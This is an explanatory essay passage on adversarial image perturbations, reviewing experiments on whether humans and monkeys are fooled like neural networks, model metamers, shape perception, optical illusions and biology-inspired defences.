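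In one experiment, 38 people saw pictures for about 0.07 seconds each, followed by flashing noise, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some pictures had an added pattern designed to make neural networks misclassify them. As a control, others had the same pattern added upside down, which makes a picture just as noisy but changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors when the pattern was the right way up.

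In another condition, neither of the two available answers was right. For example, people choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance. Noise that merely hid the aeroplane would not have favoured one wrong answer over the other.

A brief display leaves little time for later brain areas to send signals back to earlier ones, so it may make human vision more like a network that processes an image once. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues therefore removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed two copies of one photograph side by side, each altered differently, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three versions. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the average effects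 in these versions and in the brief display. The paper appears to reuse the 2018 data for the brief display.

| What people saw | Time to look | Change per pixel | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture altered towards the wrong answer | About 0.07 seconds | 32 steps | 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with the control |
| The same task with cats and dogs only | Unlimited | 32 steps | 13.5% errors, compared with 8.9% for the control |
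| Two copies of a cat, one altered to be more cat-like and one less | Unlimited | 2 to 16 steps | Agreed with the networks 3 to 5 points more often than chance |
| Two copies of another object, one altered towards "cat" and one with the same pattern mirrored | Unlimited | 2 to 16 steps | 5 to 7 points above chance |
| Two copies of another object, altered towards different classes | Unlimited | 2 to 16 steps | 5 to 7 points above chance |

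The version in the last row is the most convincing. People gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on which class the question named, so they weren't just picking the sharper or the dirtier copy. But they had to answer odd questions, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

With changes of only 2 steps, people in this version agreed with the networks 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the images agreed 85.3% of the time, a shift from chance well over ten times as large. When people classified a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 steps. Faint patterns therefore do affect people, but mainly when the visible content does not settle the answer, whereas in a network they can override the visible content.

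Earlier experiments that found agreement between people and networks used more obvious changes to the images. One test in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* changed as many as 14% of the pixels in a handwritten digit, often in salient places. Veerabadran's team point out that with changes like these, people can make an educated guess about what others would answer.

People and networks seem to agree more because they learn from similar scenes than because they have a similar design. Vision transformers pass information across the whole image at once, which makes them less like the visual cortex than convolutional networks are. Yet when people compared pictures altered with each type of network, they judged the transformer's version closer to the target class in 60% to 63% of trials. The transformer's changes also followed the edges of objects more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues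 conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This is good support for the premise that past conditions shape which features a brain or a network uses.

### Neurons in a monkey's brain

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, looked for the effect of small changes inside the brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to particular objects. Nobody can calculate a brain's gradient, so the team used a substitute:

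1. They fitted an artificial network to predict how strongly each site would fire.
2. They used that network's gradient to alter photographs so that a site should fire more, or less.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered photographs for a tenth of a second each.
4. They refitted the network to the new recordings and repeated the process over six days.

The size of each change was measured as the square root of the summed squares of the differences in pixel values, so turning one black pixel white is a change of 1.73. People who compared an original image with a version changed by 1 on this measure correctly judged whether the two were identical only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

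Relative to the normal variation in their firing, the monkey's neural sites were about ten times less sensitive to attack than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The comparison favours the monkey, because the attacks on the networks used exact gradients and the attacks on the brain used approximate ones.

The team also altered photographs from the category to which a site responded least. A change of about 4 was enough, on average, to make a site fire as much as it did for its preferred category. With a change of 10, sites fired an average of 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their preferred category. Most of these images, which the researchers call superstimuli, did not look like the preferred category.

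In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) object that sensitive neurons don't imply fragile perception. They assume that the altered images did not fool the monkey itself, which the experiment did not test. A whole system can be robust even if its parts are not. If the monkey's judgement depended on the average of 1,000 equally active sites, doubling the firing of one site would raise that average by a thousandth. Each image in the experiment targeted a single site, so the results don't show what a change aimed at many sites at once would do.

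Guo and colleagues suggested two explanations: the brain may correct such errors at a later stage, or primate vision may be less robust than it seems. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested people's robustness directly. Participants saw altered photographs of animals for 0.2 seconds and chose among nine categories. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make changes of size 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes were aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network had hardly any effect.

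However, 30 is a large change. A 35×35-pixel square that differs from its background by half the brightness range in each colour is a change of about 30, and a small animal would fit inside it. Guo's team had warned that above 20, an attacker can fool people just by pasting in another object. A person who then reports that object hasn't made a mistake. Gaziv's team found that blending in part of a real photograph had no effect at the same size, so the network's changes were unusually effective for their size. But people may have reported cats because the network drew a convincing cat within the limit, rather than because they mistook a dog for one.

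The same doubt applies to *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), in which researchers altered human faces until face-selective neurons in macaques responded to them as monkey faces and human observers classified them that way. According to Guo's team, the changes ranged from about 21 to 43 and were clearly visible.

### Images that only a network recognises

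Another way to compare people with networks is to ask whether they ignore the same differences. Human vision ignores some differences in light because the eye has three types of cone for colour vision. These reduce a whole spectrum to three numbers, so a screen can imitate yellow light by mixing red and green. Vision scientists call stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look the same.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks by adjusting the pixels of random noise until a chosen layer gave nearly the same output as it did for a photograph. Every later layer then gives matching output too, so the network assigns both images the same label. Groups of about 20 people viewed the resulting images and chose among 16 categories.

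People could recognise metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for late layers, where many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard networks in the main tests, including five trained on larger datasets, and with networks that had learned without labels. Repainting the training images to discourage the use of texture did not help. Two networks that recognise spoken words failed in the same way, with metamers that sounded like noise.

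Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have reliably more recognisable metamers. A network's resistance to small changes is therefore partly separate from whether it responds to the same large changes as people do, which is consistent with the trade-off Tramèr and colleagues described.

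Other networks tended to recognise the same metamers that people did. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, and that recognising objects doesn't require ignoring it. The first five networks also included three of the four that were then best at predicting brain recordings, so a network can match brain recordings well and still treat noise and a photograph as equivalent.

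As with Level Set Traversal, the images come from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often ordinary photographs cause problems. But they are strong evidence that we can't infer what a network ignores from what people ignore.

### Filled-in notches

People and networks seem to share a weakness for notches and other concave parts of objects. In *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which 178 people watched one shape move towards another. The stationary shape disappeared, and people pressed a key when they thought the two had collided. On average, they pressed 31 milliseconds earlier when the moving shape was heading for a concave side, as if the notch were partly filled in. In a second experiment, 50 people noticed a small added triangle less often when it was inside a notch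 than when it was on a part that stuck out.

The researchers trained 16 networks to separate similar shapes from their background. Early in training, the networks' outlines also filled in the notches, and for most of training the outlines changed less when a triangle appeared inside a notch than when it appeared elsewhere. To compare detection rates, they chose the threshold that made one network match people as closely as possible, but the networks detected fewer changes in notches over a wide range of thresholds.

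The likeness between the networks and people is mostly temporary. The networks matched people's collision times best partway through training, and larger networks usually passed that point sooner. By the end of training, the networks traced notches more finely than people seemed to. A simple geometric rule that closes narrow gaps in an outline matched people's times as well as the networks did. People may use a rough outline because it is good enough for predicting collisions, whereas a half-trained network uses one because it hasn't yet learned a better one. In that case, the human error would be a poor guide to a fully trained network.

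### Pathways, eye movements and predators

An animal can compensate for what one part of its visual system misses. Ingle's frogs located barriers without using the part of the brain that directs them to prey. People may also have separate systems for predicting how objects will move and for recognising them, so someone who misjudges a collision involving a notch could still draw the notch accurately. But a second pathway helps only if its output reaches the relevant decision, and the frog's ability to locate barriers apparently doesn't help it eat motionless flies.

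Eye movements might protect people from adversarial patterns, but they can explain only part of people's robustness. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so each time the eyes move, a fine pattern lands on different cells, and much of it falls where vision is too blurred to register it. In Gaziv's experiment, however, the pictures disappeared after 0.2 seconds, which leaves little time to look around, and changes made with an ordinary network still barely affected people. Tests by Crawford and colleagues also suggest that eye movements have a limited role, since mild crops and shifts rarely undid ordinary adversarial examples.

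Predators and prey also evolve in response to each other. If frogs overlook insects that keep still, insects that freeze when a frog is near will leave more offspring. Frogs that can spot motionless insects will then eat better. Ordinary training has no equivalent, because the photographs don't change in response to what the network has learned. Adversarial training is closer, since it searches for new weaknesses after every adjustment. But it searches only within a limit engineers set, while prey can evolve a different colour, shape, posture or way of moving.

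An evolutionary arms race doesn't necessarily remove a blind spot. A frog that snapped at every small dark spot might waste more energy than it gained from catching still flies. But where missing something is harmful, selection against the blind spot continues from generation to generation. A network's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, so people who want to fool a face-recognition gate can keep trying against the same network until someone retrains it.

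### Optical illusions

Optical illusions are sometimes described as the human form of out-of-distribution errors, which arise when people see something unlike what their visual system has adapted to. A well-known picture of a chequerboard is a good test of this claim. A cylinder casts a shadow across the board. A pale square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it are exactly the same shade of grey in the picture, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter.

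People see the squares as different because their visual system allows for the shadow. On a real board the squares would be different, so that answer would be right. Shadows on patterned surfaces are also common, so the picture resembles past experience. The question is unusual because it is about the ink and not the board. In Jacobsen's terms, whether f(x) is an error depends on the correct answer o(x), and here o(x) changes with the question. An overturned school bus is different, because "school bus" is the right answer however someone phrases the question.

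Many illusions are more like the cue-conflict pictures than like unfamiliar objects. Allowing for shadows, like preferring the more predictive cue, is a good strategy because it gives the right answer in almost every real scene, and people would make more mistakes without it.

Some illusions fit the out-of-distribution label better. In an autostereogram, a flat picture made of a repeating pattern, the two eyes can lock onto different copies of the pattern, which makes the picture seem to have depth. Natural scenes rarely contain such precise repetition. Even so, a person could avoid the error completely only by ignoring the small differences between the two eyes' images, which normally reveal how far away things are.

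Illusions are a poor guide to adversarial examples. As Elsayed and colleagues note, illusions generally don't resemble small changes to natural images, and nobody makes them through a search guided by a measure of error.

### Designs borrowed from biology

Even if people and networks fail on different images, copying parts of human vision might make networks more robust. Quanta Magazine's *AI Researchers Fight Noise by Turning to Biology* (2021) describes several attempts. Poggio's group at MIT trained networks on images that were sharp in one place and increasingly blurred further out, as in human vision. This made the networks more robust to attacks without reducing their accuracy on ordinary images, but adversarial training still gave more protection.

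DiCarlo's laboratory, also at MIT, added filters that imitate the first visual area of the cortex, along with random noise like that of real neurons. The resulting network was four times as accurate on adversarial images and lost very little accuracy on ordinary ones. The method outperformed adversarial training only against types of attack that the adversarial training had left out. A third group, led by Bazhenov, gave a network a "sleep" phase in which its connections changed without labels or an error signal. Fooling the network then took larger changes to the image, but it became slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

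A fourfold gain can still leave a network far from robust, because ordinary networks start close to zero under strong attack. DiCarlo's design also needs careful testing because its noise, which helped more than any other addition, makes the gradient vary between runs. A simple attack may therefore fail when one that averages over many runs would succeed.

Feather and colleagues compared a network that had a cortex-like first stage with one that blurred each layer's output before shrinking it, a standard signal-processing technique. The two were equally robust, and both were more robust than the unmodified network. But people recognised the blurring network's metamers more easily, so by this measure the cortex-like network was the less human-like of the two.

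Borrowing from biology has worked better for specific motion problems, as with the spinning prism for event cameras and the model of the cortex that separated moving dots from their background. In both cases, the designers knew which signal they needed to recover.

It is less clear what to copy from biology to resist adversarial examples. Zico Kolter, who develops defences that don't draw on biology, told Quanta Magazine that nobody understood human vision well enough to build a system that shares its resistance. He expected more progress from training on vastly more data. The best network in RobustBench's 2024 table fits his prediction, since it was trained on a huge number of extra images. But in 2026 Salvatore and colleagues assessed networks as still far from human robustness, so neither copying biology nor adding data had closed the gap.
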